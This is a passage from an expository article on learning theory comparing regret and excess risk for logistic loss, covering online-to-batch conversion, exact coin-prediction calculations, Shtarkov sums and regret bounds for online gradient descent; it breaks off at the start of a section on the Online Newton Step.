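# Regret and excess risk for logistic loss: what each measures and why their guarantees differ

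## The two measures and the inequality that links them

Regret and excess risk both measure how well a learning algorithm predicts, as the difference between its loss and the loss of the best member of a reference class. For regret, the data are one realised sequence, and the best member is the one with the lowest total loss on that sequence. For excess risk, the data are independent draws from a probability distribution, and the best member is the one with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. Regret is the usual measure in online learning, where an algorithm predicts each example before learning from it. Excess risk is the usual measure in statistical learning theory, where an algorithm trains on a sample and then predicts new examples. A short argument turns a bound on regret into a bound on expected excess risk. No equally general argument works in the other direction, and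 the two measures can differ greatly for logistic loss, a standard loss for probability forecasts of a yes-or-no label.

### Logistic loss and linear predictors

Logistic loss (or log loss) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the label that occurred. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. For example:

- probability 0.9 on the label that occurs: loss −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats
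- probability 0.1 on the label that occurs: loss −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats

A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 incurs a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats on each label. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the whole sequence of labels. A forecaster whose total loss is 5 nats lower than another's therefore assigned the observed labels a joint probability e⁵ ≈ 148 times as large.

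Logistic regression supplies the reference class. Each example has a feature vector x with d entries and a label y, which is +1 or −1. A weight vector θ, also with d entries, gives the label +1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−⟨θ,x⟩)), where ⟨θ,x⟩ is the inner product of weights and features. The loss of θ on the example is then

ln(1 + exp(−y⟨θ,x⟩)).

The class holds every θ whose length ‖θ‖ is at most B, and the features satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ R. On linearly separable data, where some weight vector classifies every example correctly, lengthening that vector pushes the total loss towards zero. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, point out that the loss then has no finite minimiser, so a best weight vector exists only once a maximum length is fixed. The bounds B and R also keep the inner products between −BR and BR, so no member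 of the class gives a label a probability below about exp(−BR).

A proper learner commits to one weight vector from the class before it sees the next features, while an improper learner may output any probability. Averaging the probabilities from two weight vectors can produce a predictor outside the class. For example, with one-dimensional features, averaging the probabilities from θ = 0 and θ = 20 gives 0.75 at both x = 1 and x = 0.5, to four decimal places. A single weight vector cannot do this, because its log-odds ⟨θ,x⟩ at x = 1 must be twice those at x = 0.5. The proper learner has to commit before seeing x because otherwise it could reproduce almost any probability by picking a suitable θ for each x, which would make it effectively improper.

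### Definitions side by side

Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, set up both problems over the same ball of weight vectors, which makes the comparison easy. In the online problem there are n rounds. In round t an adversary picks an example (xₜ, yₜ), the learner gives the label yₜ some probability qₜ(yₜ | xₜ) without having seen it, and then the learner sees the label and pays. The regret is

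Regₙ = Σₜ −ln qₜ(yₜ | xₜ) − min over ‖θ‖ ≤ B of Σₜ ln(1 + exp(−yₜ⟨θ,xₜ⟩)).

The fixed θ that attains the minimum is the comparator.

In the statistical problem, examples (x, y) come from an unknown distribution P. The risk L(q) of a predictor q is its expected loss on a fresh draw from P. Let L⋆ be the lowest risk of any weight vector with ‖θ‖ ≤ B, and let θ⋆ be a vector that attains it. A learner trains on n independent draws from P and returns a predictor q, whose excess risk is L(q) − L⋆.

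| | Regret | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data | any sequence of n examples | n independent draws from one distribution P |
| What is random | nothing, apart from coin flips inside the learner | the sample, and through it the predictor |
| Worst case over | sequences, including those an adversary builds in reply to the learner | distributions P |
| Comparator may depend on | the whole realised sequence, later labels included | P, but never the sample |
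| What the learner is judged on | n successive predictions, each scored once | one final predictor, scored on all future draws |
| Unit | total nats over n rounds | nats per example |

In his June 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi calls regret the online counterpart of estimation error and notes that there is no statistical risk without a source of random data. Dividing regret by n puts it on the same scale as estimation error.

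A proper learner's excess risk is never negative, because its weight vector lies in the class and so cannot have lower risk than the best one there, whereas an improper learner's excess risk can be negative. Regret can be negative for either kind of learner, because even a proper learner may change its weight vector from round to round while the comparator stays fixed.

### From regret to excess risk

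Online-to-batch conversion links the two measures. It runs a sequential learner once through n independent draws, keeps the successive predictors q₁, …, qₙ, and returns their average q̄, which gives each label the mean of the n probabilities they assign to it. The idea is old. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023) recalls that Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a mistake bound for the Perceptron, an early online classifier, to bound its expected risk. The proof uses three facts.

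*The loss is convex.* If two predictors give the observed label 0.9 and 0.1, their losses average 1.204, while the averaged probability 0.5 costs only 0.693. The same inequality holds for n predictors and in expectation over fresh examples, so

L(q̄) ≤ (1/n) Σₜ L(qₜ).

Logistic loss is also convex in θ. A proper learner can therefore average its weight vectors instead of its probabilities and stay proper.

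*Each round's loss is an unbiased estimate of a risk.* The predictor qₜ depends only on the first t − 1 examples, and example t is independent of them, so given those examples the expected loss in round t is L(qₜ). Summing over rounds shows that the learner's expected total loss equals the expected value of Σₜ L(qₜ). This step requires a fresh example in every round. Orabona stresses that if the learner instead draws its examples with replacement from a stored sample, the same argument bounds the average loss on that sample, not the risk.

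*The hindsight minimum is on average no larger than n times the best risk.* Let Mₙ be the smallest average training loss, which is the minimum in the definition of regret divided by n. On every sequence, Mₙ is at most the average loss of θ⋆. Since θ⋆ does not depend on the sample, its average loss has expectation L⋆, so E[Mₙ] ≤ L⋆. The gap between E[Mₙ] and L⋆ can be large when n is small. For example, suppose n = 1, the feature vector has length 1, and the label is a fair coin flip. If B = 20, the comparator chosen in hindsight has almost zero loss, while L⋆ is 0.693.

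Putting these together gives

E[L(q̄)] − L⋆ ≤ (1/n) E[Σₜ L(qₜ)] − L⋆ = (1/n) E[Σₜ −ln qₜ(yₜ | xₜ)] − L⋆ ≤ E[Regₙ] / n.

If a learner's regret is at most 100 nats on every sequence of a million examples, then for a million examples drawn independently from any distribution P, the averaged predictor has expected excess risk of at most 0.0001 nats. The labels need not follow a logistic model.

Orabona uses this conversion to show that online algorithms, though designed for adversarial data, need not do poorly on random data. For general convex losses with bounded slope, a simple online method plus averaging attains the best possible rate, 1/√n. For logistic loss, averaging can add a factor of order log n to the rate, because the average includes predictors from the earliest rounds, which had seen little data. The guarantee also holds only in expectation, and for an improper learner the excess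 risk of q̄ can be large on a substantial share of samples while its mean stays small.

### What the conversion throws away

The derivation contains an exact identity as well as a bound. Start from the expected regret, replace the learner's expected total loss by the expected sum of risks, and then add and subtract n L⋆:

E[Regₙ] = Σₜ E[L(qₜ) − L⋆] + n (L⋆ − E[Mₙ]).

Expected regret is the expected cumulative excess risk of the successive predictors plus n times the gap between the lowest risk in the class and the expected minimum of the average training loss. This second term is never negative and depends only on the class, the distribution and n, not on the learner. It arises because the comparator is fitted to the same labels it is scored on, while the learner must predict each label before seeing it.

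How large is the last term? Take a regular, well-specified model. Well-specified means that the true label probabilities follow some θ⋆ in the class; regular means, roughly, that θ⋆ lies inside the ball, that every direction of θ affects the predictions, and that n is large. Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimator, the weight vector with the smallest total loss on the sample. Near its minimum the total training loss is close to a quadratic bowl, so

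(total loss of θ⋆) − (total loss of θ̂) ≈ ½ n (θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ⋆),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at θ⋆. The left-hand side has expectation n(L⋆ − E[Mₙ]), exactly the term in question. On the right, √n(θ̂ − θ⋆) is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹, which turns the expression into half the sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1. The term is therefore about d/2.

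The same quadratic gives the excess risk of θ̂ to leading order. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2020), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, use it to derive that the expected excess risk of maximum likelihood is d/(2n) to leading order. So in the regular case, the fitted model's training loss is about d/(2n) below L⋆ and its risk is about d/(2n) above L⋆.

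In a misspecified model, no member of the class gives the true probabilities, and the trace of H⁻¹G replaces d in the constant, where G is the covariance matrix of the loss gradient at θ⋆. When the model is well-specified, G = H and the trace is d. Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, study the identity's last term, which they call d(n), as the difference between expected regret and cumulative excess risk, which coding theorists call redundancy. (The printed line relating the two has the wrong sign; their own definitions make expected regret the larger.) For one-parameter exponential families with finitely many outcomes, they prove that the term tends to half the ratio of the true variance to the variance under the best model. This ratio can be above or below 1. In an extreme case, where a count always equals 4 and the model is Poisson,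 every sample gives a fitted mean of 4, which is also the best mean for the distribution, so the last term is zero.

### Why the inequality runs one way

A bound on the excess risk of the final predictor does not imply any bound on regret, even on independent data. A learner could output probability 0.5 for the first 500,000 of a million rounds and then fit a good model to all the data it has seen. Its final predictor may be excellent, but its total loss includes 346,574 nats from the first half, nearly all of which is regret if some weight vector predicts the data almost perfectly.

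On independent data, the identity can also be used to bound expected regret from bounds on expected excess risk, if those bounds are available at every step and not just the last. The regret bound is the sum of the excess risk bounds plus the identity's last term. For instance, a learner whose excess risk after t examples is about d/(2t) has cumulative excess risk of about (d/2) ln n. But this bounds only the average regret over sequences that P generates, and doesn't cover other kinds of data.

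Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, describe exactly how much other data there is. Their result covers games in which the learner picks points from a compact convex set and pays a bounded convex loss, so it applies to a proper learner for logistic regression with bounded weights and features. The minimax regret is the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee against the worst sequence. They prove that it equals the maximum, over all joint distributions of the n examples, of

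E[ Σₜ (lowest expected loss in round t, given the past) − (total loss of the best fixed θ in hindsight) ].

The proof applies von Neumann's minimax theorem round by round, starting from the last, to swap the order of play. The adversary then moves first, announcing the distribution of the next example given the past, and the learner replies with the best weight vector for that distribution. One of the strategies the adversary maximizes over is to draw every example independently from one P. A learner who knows P plays θ⋆ every time and has no excess risk, so for this strategy the expression reduces to n(L⋆ − E[Mₙ]), the last term of the identity.

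Dependent processes can be harder. Suppose θ is drawn at random, hidden from the learner, and used to generate all the labels. Early labels then carry information about later ones, and a learner who knows how the labels are generated still has to learn θ. In a regular model the identity's last term stays near d/2 when the learner knows P, while a hidden θ adds an amount that grows like (d/2) ln n. In Abernethy and colleagues' ordering, the worst regret over independent draws from a single distribution is at most the worst over independent draws from changing distributions, which is at most the worst over all processes.

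A more erratic process can produce lower regret. In one of their examples, the learner predicts a number under absolute error, and the outcome in round t is uniform on the t-th of n equal slices of the interval from 0 to 1. A learner who knows the process predicts the middle of each slice. Over 100 rounds, it expects to lose about 0.25 in total, while the best fixed number, near one half, loses about 25. The regret is strongly negative because no fixed number predicts well. Regret is highest when the next outcome is hard to predict but some fixed choice does well in hindsight.

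A regret bound covers all of these processes because it holds for every sequence they could produce, while an excess-risk bound applies only to independent draws from a single distribution. This is the main reason small excess risk is sometimes achievable when small regret is not.

### Excess risk, test loss and the generalisation gap

Practitioners rarely see regret or excess risk directly. They see test loss, the average loss on held-out examples, which estimates the risk L(q). Excess risk is L(q) − L⋆, and L⋆ can be large when the labels are noisy.

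An experiment by Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, shows how much it matters to subtract the lowest achievable risk. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random one, and tested them against labels randomised in the same way. The best possible predictor then gives each class probability 1/10, for an expected loss of ln 10 = 2.303 nats. At one network width, ordinary gradient training gave a mean test loss of 8.659 nats, while averaging the probabilities of networks from eight noisy training runs, which approximates Bayesian averaging, gave 2.303. The averaged predictor's excess risk was therefore about zero, against 6.356 nats for the ordinary networks, although a test loss of 2.303 would be very poor on clean labels.

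The generalisation gap is a third quantity, the risk of a predictor minus its average training loss. It can be tiny even for a useless predictor. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained neural network, which does about as badly on the training set as on new data. In logistic regression, the weight vector θ = 0 has loss ln 2 on every example, seen or unseen, so its gap is exactly zero, but its excess risk is close to ln 2 ≈ 0.693 if another weight vector predicts almost perfectly.

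*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) writes excess risk as the sum of the generalisation gap, the optimisation error (how far the predictor's training loss lies above the minimum Mₙ), and a remainder Mₙ − L⋆. The remainder is the identity's last term divided by n with its sign reversed, so it is never positive on average. A small expected gap therefore guarantees small expected excess risk for a predictor that minimises training loss, because its optimisation error is zero, but not for θ = 0, whose optimisation error is large. For maximum likelihood in the regular case, the expected gap is about d/n and the expected remainder is about −d/(2n), so the expected excess risk is about d/(2n).

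*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that some people call the generalisation gap "generalization error" or even "excess risk". It is also a mistake to treat test loss minus training loss as the gap itself. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), doing so can hide the effects of test-set noise, data reuse and distribution shift. The noise alone can be much larger than the excess risk. If the loss on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a test set of a million examples estimates the risk to within about ±0.0005. An excess risk of d/(2n) with d = 10 and n = 1,000,000 is 0.000005, a hundred times smaller.

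### Other meanings of "regret"

Some papers use "regret" for what the definitions above call excess risk. In *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2017) study regression with squared loss on independent draws, with no sequence and no comparator chosen in hindsight. Their "minimax regret" is the smallest worst-case expected excess risk over all distributions, without assuming that the model is correct. They reserve "minimax risk" for the well-specified case. They find that the two quantities shrink at the same rate unless the class is very rich, a result about misspecification that does not apply to online learning against an adversary.

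*Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses "regret" for the learner's expected total log loss minus that of the true conditional probabilities. This is cumulative excess risk in a well-specified model, and the paper distinguishes it from regret against the best fixed parameter in hindsight. By the identity, expected hindsight regret is larger by about d/2 in a regular model, which is small compared with a total of order (d/2) ln n. In other models the two can differ by much more. Cheng and Spiegel use "batch regret" for the smallest worst-case expected excess loss on one fresh example.

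The two measures differ in their comparator. Regret, as the term is used from here on, is measured against the best parameter for the realised sequence. Excess risk, possibly summed over rounds, is measured against the best parameter for a distribution or against the true distribution itself.

### A running setting

All later comparisons use d = 10 parameters, weight vectors of length at most B = 20, feature vectors of length at most R = 1, and n = 1,000,000 rounds or samples. Predictors in the class can then give a label a probability as low as 2 × 10⁻⁹, and their loss on one example never exceeds about 20 nats. A learner that always outputs 0.5 has a total loss of 693,147 nats, so its regret is at most that. A regret bound above 693,147 nats is therefore uninformative, as is an excess-risk bound above 0.693 nats.

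Choosing B = 20 makes the dependence on B easy to see. Some guarantees for logistic regression contain the factor exp(B), which is about 485 million here and far larger than n, while others contain only ln B, which is about 3. The regular-case approximations, which give 5 nats for the identity's last term and 0.000005 for the excess risk of maximum likelihood, are reliable when θ⋆ is short, but B = 20 also allows a long θ⋆. If θ⋆ has length near 20 and the features point along it, the second derivative of the loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per example. A million examples then contribute a total curvature of only about 0.002 in that direction, which is too little for the quadratic approximation to hold.

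## Predicting a coin: both measures computed exactly

Suppose that every feature vector is the single number 1. Logistic regression then has one weight θ, the intercept, and gives the label +1 (heads) the same probability, 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), in every round. This is a model of a coin with an unknown bias, for which both regret and excess risk can be computed exactly. With |θ| at most 20, as in the running setting, the class covers every bias between about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the calculations below use the full range from 0 to 1. Most of them are for n = 1,000 tosses.

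### The add-one rule and its regret

After t tosses with k heads, the add-one rule gives heads the probability (k + 1)/(t + 2). This is 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 after one head, and 11/12 after ten heads in a row. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy, and the deviations of the missing mass*, traces the rule to Laplace, who derived it by an early form of Bayesian reasoning. The rule is a mixture predictor because it averages all possible biases, which start with equal weight and are then weighted by how well each predicted the past tosses. It is also a proper learner, because with a constant feature every probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some weight θ.

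The probability that the rule gives to a whole sequence is the product of its n predictions. The denominators are 2, 3, …, n + 1, with product (n + 1)!. The first head contributes a numerator of 1, the second a numerator of 2, and so on, and the same holds for tails. A sequence with k heads therefore gets the probability

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! = 1 / ((n + 1) · C(n,k)),

where C(n,k) is the number of sequences of length n with k heads. For example, heads, tails, heads gets 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 = 1/12, which is 1/(4 · 3). The order of the tosses makes no difference. In effect the rule gives each possible number of heads the same probability, 1/(n + 1), and divides it equally among the sequences with that number.

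The best fixed bias in hindsight is k/n, and it gives the sequence the probability (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

Regₙ = ln(n + 1) + ln[ C(n,k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a coin of bias k/n shows exactly k heads in n tosses. It cannot exceed 1, so the regret is at most ln(n + 1) on every sequence. Here are some values for 1,000 tosses, in nats:

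| Heads | Loss of the best fixed bias | Loss of the add-one rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 693.15 | 696.38 | 3.23 |
| 100 | 325.08 | 328.82 | 3.74 |
| 10 | 56.00 | 60.84 | 4.84 |
| 1 | 7.91 | 13.82 | 5.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

With 500 heads, the bracket is 0.0252 and its logarithm is −3.68, so the regret is 6.91 − 3.68 = 3.23. The regret is largest when all tosses land the same way, where it equals ln 1001 ≈ 6.91. The rule predicts such sequences very well, but its regret is still large because the best fixed bias predicts them perfectly.

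### Excess risk on a fair coin

If the coin is fair, the lowest risk in the class is ln 2 per toss. The rule's total loss on a sequence with K heads is ln 1001 + ln C(1000,K). Averaging this over the distribution of K gives the expected total loss, and subtracting 1000 ln 2 from that gives a cumulative excess risk of 2.73 nats.

The expected regret is 3.23 nats. This matches the regret at 500 heads to two decimals, because the regret hardly changes over the range of heads that a fair coin usually produces (it is also 3.23 at 450 heads). The expected regret exceeds the summed expected excess risk by 0.50 nats. This difference is the last term of the identity in the first section, which is about d/2 in a regular model, with d = 1 here.

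The final predictor uses all 1,000 tosses. When the true bias is 1/2 and the prediction is q, the excess risk is close to 2(q − 1/2)². The expected value of (q − 1/2)² is 250/1002², so the final predictor's expected excess risk is about 0.0005 nats. The same rule's regret per round on the same coin is 3.23/1000, or about 0.0032 nats, which is more than six times as large.

### Where the factor log n comes from

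For a coin of bias p, the excess risk of a nearby prediction q is about (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). If q is estimated from t tosses, its expected squared error is about p(1 − p)/t. The p(1 − p) factors cancel, so the expected excess risk is about 1/(2t). In *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026) prove that this is the leading term for every rule that adds a fixed positive constant to both the heads and tails counts, as long as the bias stays away from 0 and 1.

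Adding up 1/(2t) over n rounds gives about (1/2) ln n, which is 3.45 for 1,000 tosses. On a fair coin the add-one rule pays only 2.73, because its first guess happens to be correct. Much of this comes early:

- the first 100 tosses cost 1.59 nats
- the last 500 tosses cost 0.35 nats

Doubling the number of tosses adds about (1/2) ln 2 = 0.35 nats to the regret, whether from 500 to 1,000 or from 500,000 to a million. Regret per round spreads the regret from the early tosses over all rounds, so it overstates the final predictor's excess risk. The ratio between the two grows with the length of the sequence. With a million tosses, half of them heads, the regret is 6.68 nats, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per round, while the final predictor's excess risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 13 times smaller.

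The guarantee from online-to-batch conversion is the expected regret divided by n, so it contains the log n. Whether the averaged predictor is that much worse than the final one depends on the coin. On a fair coin, the average of the first 1,000 predictions has about twice the squared error of the final prediction. Its excess risk is about 0.001, well below the guaranteed 0.0032. On a coin with two heads, the successive predictions give tails the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1001, which average 0.0065. The averaged predictor's excess risk is also 0.0065, close to the guaranteed 0.0069, while the final predictor's is only 0.0010. Mourtada and Gaïffas attribute the extra log n to this averaging, which is right for the two-headed coin. For the fair coin, most of the gap between the guarantee and the final predictor's excess risk comes from the proof, which bounds the risk of the average by the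 average of the risks.

A regret bound alone does not justify using the final predictor instead, since it limits only the sum over rounds. A separate, short argument covers the add-one rule. In *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, Fogel and Feder (2025) take a fixed sequence of N outcomes, predict each one from the other N − 1, and compare the average loss with that of the best fixed bias for the whole sequence. Suppose the sequence has k heads. When one head is held out, the add-one rule gives heads probability k/(N + 1), while the best fixed bias gives k/N, which is larger by a factor of (N + 1)/N. The factor is the same when a tail is held out. The rule's leave-one-out regret is therefore exactly ln(1 + 1/N) on every sequence.

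If the tosses are independent draws, holding out one of n + 1 tosses is equivalent to training on n and predicting a fresh one. Since the best fixed bias in hindsight has an expected average loss of at most L⋆, the final predictor's expected excess risk is at most

ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)),

whatever the bias. Mourtada states this bound as a special case of one for any number of outcomes. For n = 1,000 it is 0.0010, and the two-headed coin attains it exactly. There is no log n, because this argument never uses a predictor trained on only a few tosses. (The maximum likelihood estimator, k/n, has no such bound, since it gives a side of the coin it has not seen the probability zero.)

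The bound is twice the excess risk on a fair coin, and part of that gap comes from adding one rather than a smaller constant. Bondaschi and Gastpar recall that the best constant is about 0.509, which lowers the worst-case excess risk to about 0.509/n. But Fogel and Feder prove that, against fixed sequences, no rule can get the worst leave-one-out regret below 1/N to leading order. The hard cases are sequences in which nearly all outcomes agree. When features replace the constant 1, the exact cancellation no longer occurs, and removing the log n requires a predictor designed to do so.

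### The Shtarkov sum

Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret a learner can guarantee. For log loss, it has an exact formula when the learner may output any probabilities and either there are no features or the learner knows them all in advance (the transductive setting).

The Shtarkov sum S is the sum, over all label sequences, of the highest probability that any member of the class gives each sequence. It exceeds 1 because different sequences may use different members of the class. A learner's probabilities for the sequences must add up to 1, so it cannot give every sequence more than 1/S times its maximum, and its regret is at least ln S on at least one sequence. Normalized maximum likelihood gives every sequence exactly 1/S times its maximum, so its regret is ln S on all of them. The minimax regret is therefore ln S. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and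 Games*, credit the result to Shtarkov.

With two tosses, the best fixed bias for each sequence gives two heads probability 1, two tails 1, and each mixed sequence 1/4. These four probabilities sum to S = 2.5, so the minimax regret is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. Normalized maximum likelihood gives two heads probability 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the add-one rule gives it 1/3, for a regret of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

For n tosses, the C(n,k) sequences with k heads together contribute

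C(n,k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

the same expression that appeared in the regret of the add-one rule. Away from the extremes, this is close to 1/√(2πn p(1 − p)) with p = k/n, and summing over k gives S ≈ √(πn/2). The minimax regret is therefore about (1/2) ln(πn/2). For 1,000 tosses S is about 40.3 and its logarithm about 3.70 nats. One can think of S as roughly the number of different biases that 1,000 tosses can tell apart. The standard error of an estimated bias shrinks like 1/√n, so this number grows like √n, and its logarithm like (1/2) ln n.

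The add-one rule has regret slightly below 3.70 nats on balanced sequences and much higher regret on lopsided ones. Adding 1/2 to each count instead gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, a mixture with more initial weight on extreme biases. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound its regret on every sequence by (1/2) ln n + ln 2, or 4.15 nats here. It is also more convenient than normalized maximum likelihood, whose predictions depend on the length of the game. For example, normalized maximum likelihood gives two opening heads probability 0.400 in a game of two tosses and 0.397 in a game of three.

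A forecaster can easily have small regret on most sequences if its regret on the rest is ignored. Over 1,000 tosses, a forecaster that always gives heads probability 1/2 has regret of at most about 5 nats on any sequence with 450 to 550 heads, and more than 99.8% of all sequences fall in that range. If all 1,000 tosses are heads, its regret is 693 nats. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi reach a different result by counting possible numbers of heads, k, instead of sequences. For any forecaster and most values of k, only a small share of the sequences with k heads can have regret far below (1/2) ln n.

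### Several parameters

Predicting ten coins tossed in turn is a logistic regression problem with d = 10. The feature vector has a 1 in the position of the coin being tossed and zeros elsewhere. Over a million rounds, each coin gets 100,000 tosses. The best bias for one coin doesn't depend on the others, so the Shtarkov sum is the product of ten single-coin sums. With no limit on the weights, the minimax regret is 10 × 5.98 = 59.8 nats, or 0.00006 per round. If the ten biases are moderate, the final add-one predictor has an expected excess risk of about 1/200,000, or 0.000005, on each coin, which is about 12 times less than the regret per round.

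The same pattern, (d/2) ln n against d/(2n), holds in any regular model with d parameters. A formula in lecture notes by Duchi for a Stanford course gives the next term as well. When the data come from the parameter value θ, the cumulative excess risk of a mixture predictor is approximately

(d/2) ln(n/(2πe)) + (1/2) ln det I(θ) + ln(1/π(θ)).

Here π is the density of the initial weights, and I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. For a fair coin parametrised by its bias, I = 4, and the add-one rule has π = 1. With n = 1,000 the formula gives 2.03 + 0.69 + 0 = 2.73, the figure found above. For a coin of bias 0.1 it gives 3.24. The choice of initial weights matters only up to a constant because the last term does not grow with n.

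For features other than separate coins, the coefficient of the logarithm can change. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) bounds the logarithm of the Shtarkov sum by d ln(en/d) for every set of n feature vectors, with no limit on the weights. For d = 10 and a million rounds, this is 125 nats. In the proof, each logistic label is the outcome of comparing ⟨θ,x⟩ with a random threshold. Once the thresholds are fixed, each example splits the space of weight vectors in two along a hyperplane, and the Shtarkov sum is at most the expected number of regions that the n hyperplanes create.

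Their bound is about twice the regret for ten coins, and they show that some features come close to it. In one dimension, the construction uses features 1, A, A², and so on, with A tending to infinity. The Shtarkov sum for m such features approaches m + 1, compared with about √(πm/2) for m coin tosses. No single bound holds for the lengths of these features, so the example does not apply to the running setting, where the inner products stay between −20 and 20. For bounded weights and features, Shamir (2020), in *Logistic Regression Regret*, gives bounds on the minimax regret in which (d/2) ln n is the dominant term when d is fixed. In the running setting, the leading terms of the lower and upper bounds are about 36 and 76 nats.

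### Memory of unbounded length

Counting parameters is not enough when their number is unlimited. Aggarwal studies a sequence in which the learner sees a random sign, +1 or −1, before each label. The log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of all past signs. The coefficient θⱼ of the sign seen j steps back is unknown, but its absolute value is at most a known rⱼ, and the rⱼ add up to at most B. So B limits the size of the log-odds, as the product BR does in the running setting. Aggarwal analyzes the smallest worst-case regret against the true source, which is cumulative excess risk.

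Aggarwal proves that for every such sequence r and every number of rounds it lies between

0.0074 · Γₙ(r) / max(1, B²) and (1/2) · Γₙ(r), where Γₙ(r) = Σⱼ ln(1 + (n − j + 1) rⱼ²)

and the sum runs over j from 1 to n. (Aggarwal writes T for n, hence Γ_T(r).) The number n − j + 1 counts the rounds in which coefficient j affects the label. A single coefficient with r₁ = 1 contributes at most (1/2) ln(1 + n), which is 6.9 nats for a million rounds and matches the coin's (1/2) ln n. If r₁ = 0.001, the upper bound is only (1/2) ln 2 = 0.35. The data can barely distinguish such a coefficient from zero, so not knowing it costs little.

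B appears only in the lower bound. The proof shrinks all the coefficients until the log-odds stay between −1 and 1, where the labels remain noisy enough for a curvature estimate to hold, and this weakens the bound by a factor of B². At B = 20 the lower constant is 0.0000185, about 27,000 times smaller than 1/2. The bounds therefore determine how the regret grows but constrain its size only loosely.

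Often 1/2 is nevertheless the exact constant in the limit. This happens if and only if the coefficients that cannot be estimated well from the data contribute a negligible share of Γₙ(r). With k nonzero bounds rⱼ, the regret is (k/2) ln n plus a constant. If the bounds fall exponentially, rⱼ = A exp(−αj), the regret is close to ln²(A²n)/(8α). For A = 1, α = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is 239 nats. About 69 coefficients are then large enough to matter, and (1/2) ln n for each would total 477 nats. The upper bound comes from a mixture predictor that starts with independent normal weights of standard deviation rⱼ. The proof of the lower bound relies on independent random signs, so the result does not cover inputs that an adversary picks.

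If the bounds fall only polynomially, as rⱼ = A j⁻ˢ with s > 1, the regret grows like n^(1/(2s)), and the exact constant is unknown. The average excess risk over all rounds then exceeds the final value by a much smaller factor than it did for the coin. When cumulative excess risk grows smoothly like nᵃ, the excess risk in the last round is about a times the average. For s = 2, a is 1/4, so the average is about four times the final value however long the sequence. The extra factor of log n arises when cumulative excess risk grows only logarithmically, as it does for a coin and for any regular model with a fixed number of parameters.

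## Learners that must commit to one weight vector: both measures are poor together

Committing to a weight in advance is no disadvantage in the coin problem, but it can be a large one when the features vary. For some data, every proper learner has large regret and large excess risk until n is exponentially large in B. The formulas below take R = 1, as before, so inner products stay between −B and B.

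### Online gradient descent: a bound from the slope

Let p be the probability that θ gives to the label that occurred. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −(1 − p) y x, which has length at most 1. Online gradient descent starts at θ₁ = 0. After each round it subtracts ηgₜ from θₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of that round's loss and η is a fixed step size. If the result is longer than B, the algorithm shrinks it to length B.

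The regret bound comes from following the squared distance between θₜ and the comparator, called u here. Shrinking never increases this distance, because u lies in the ball. Therefore

‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩ + η².

Because the loss is convex, the learner's loss in round t exceeds that of u by at most ⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩. So whenever the learner loses much ground to u, its next weight vector is closer to u. The squared distance starts at B² or less and cannot fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Adding up the rounds gives

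Regₙ ≤ B²/(2η) + ηn/2,

which equals B√n for η = B/√n. In the running setting the step size is 0.02 and the regret is at most 20,000 nats. By online-to-batch conversion, the average of the weight vectors has expected excess risk of at most 0.02. A learner that does not know n can use steps that shrink like 1/√t. For these the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a bound that comes to 3B√n here, or 60,000 nats.

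The proof uses only convexity and the bound on the slope, and the same textbook shows that no algorithm can improve on √n from these two properties alone. Its example uses linear losses with random signs, so every point has an expected loss of zero and no learner has any excess risk. But the signs rarely balance exactly, so the best fixed point in hindsight has a total loss about √n below zero. The regret comes entirely from the last term of the identity in the first section. A better bound for logistic loss has to use its curvature.

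### Online Newton Step: a bound from the curvature

A function f is α-exp-concave if exp(−α f(θ)) is a concave function of θ. For a twice differentiable f, Orabona proves that this is equivalent to

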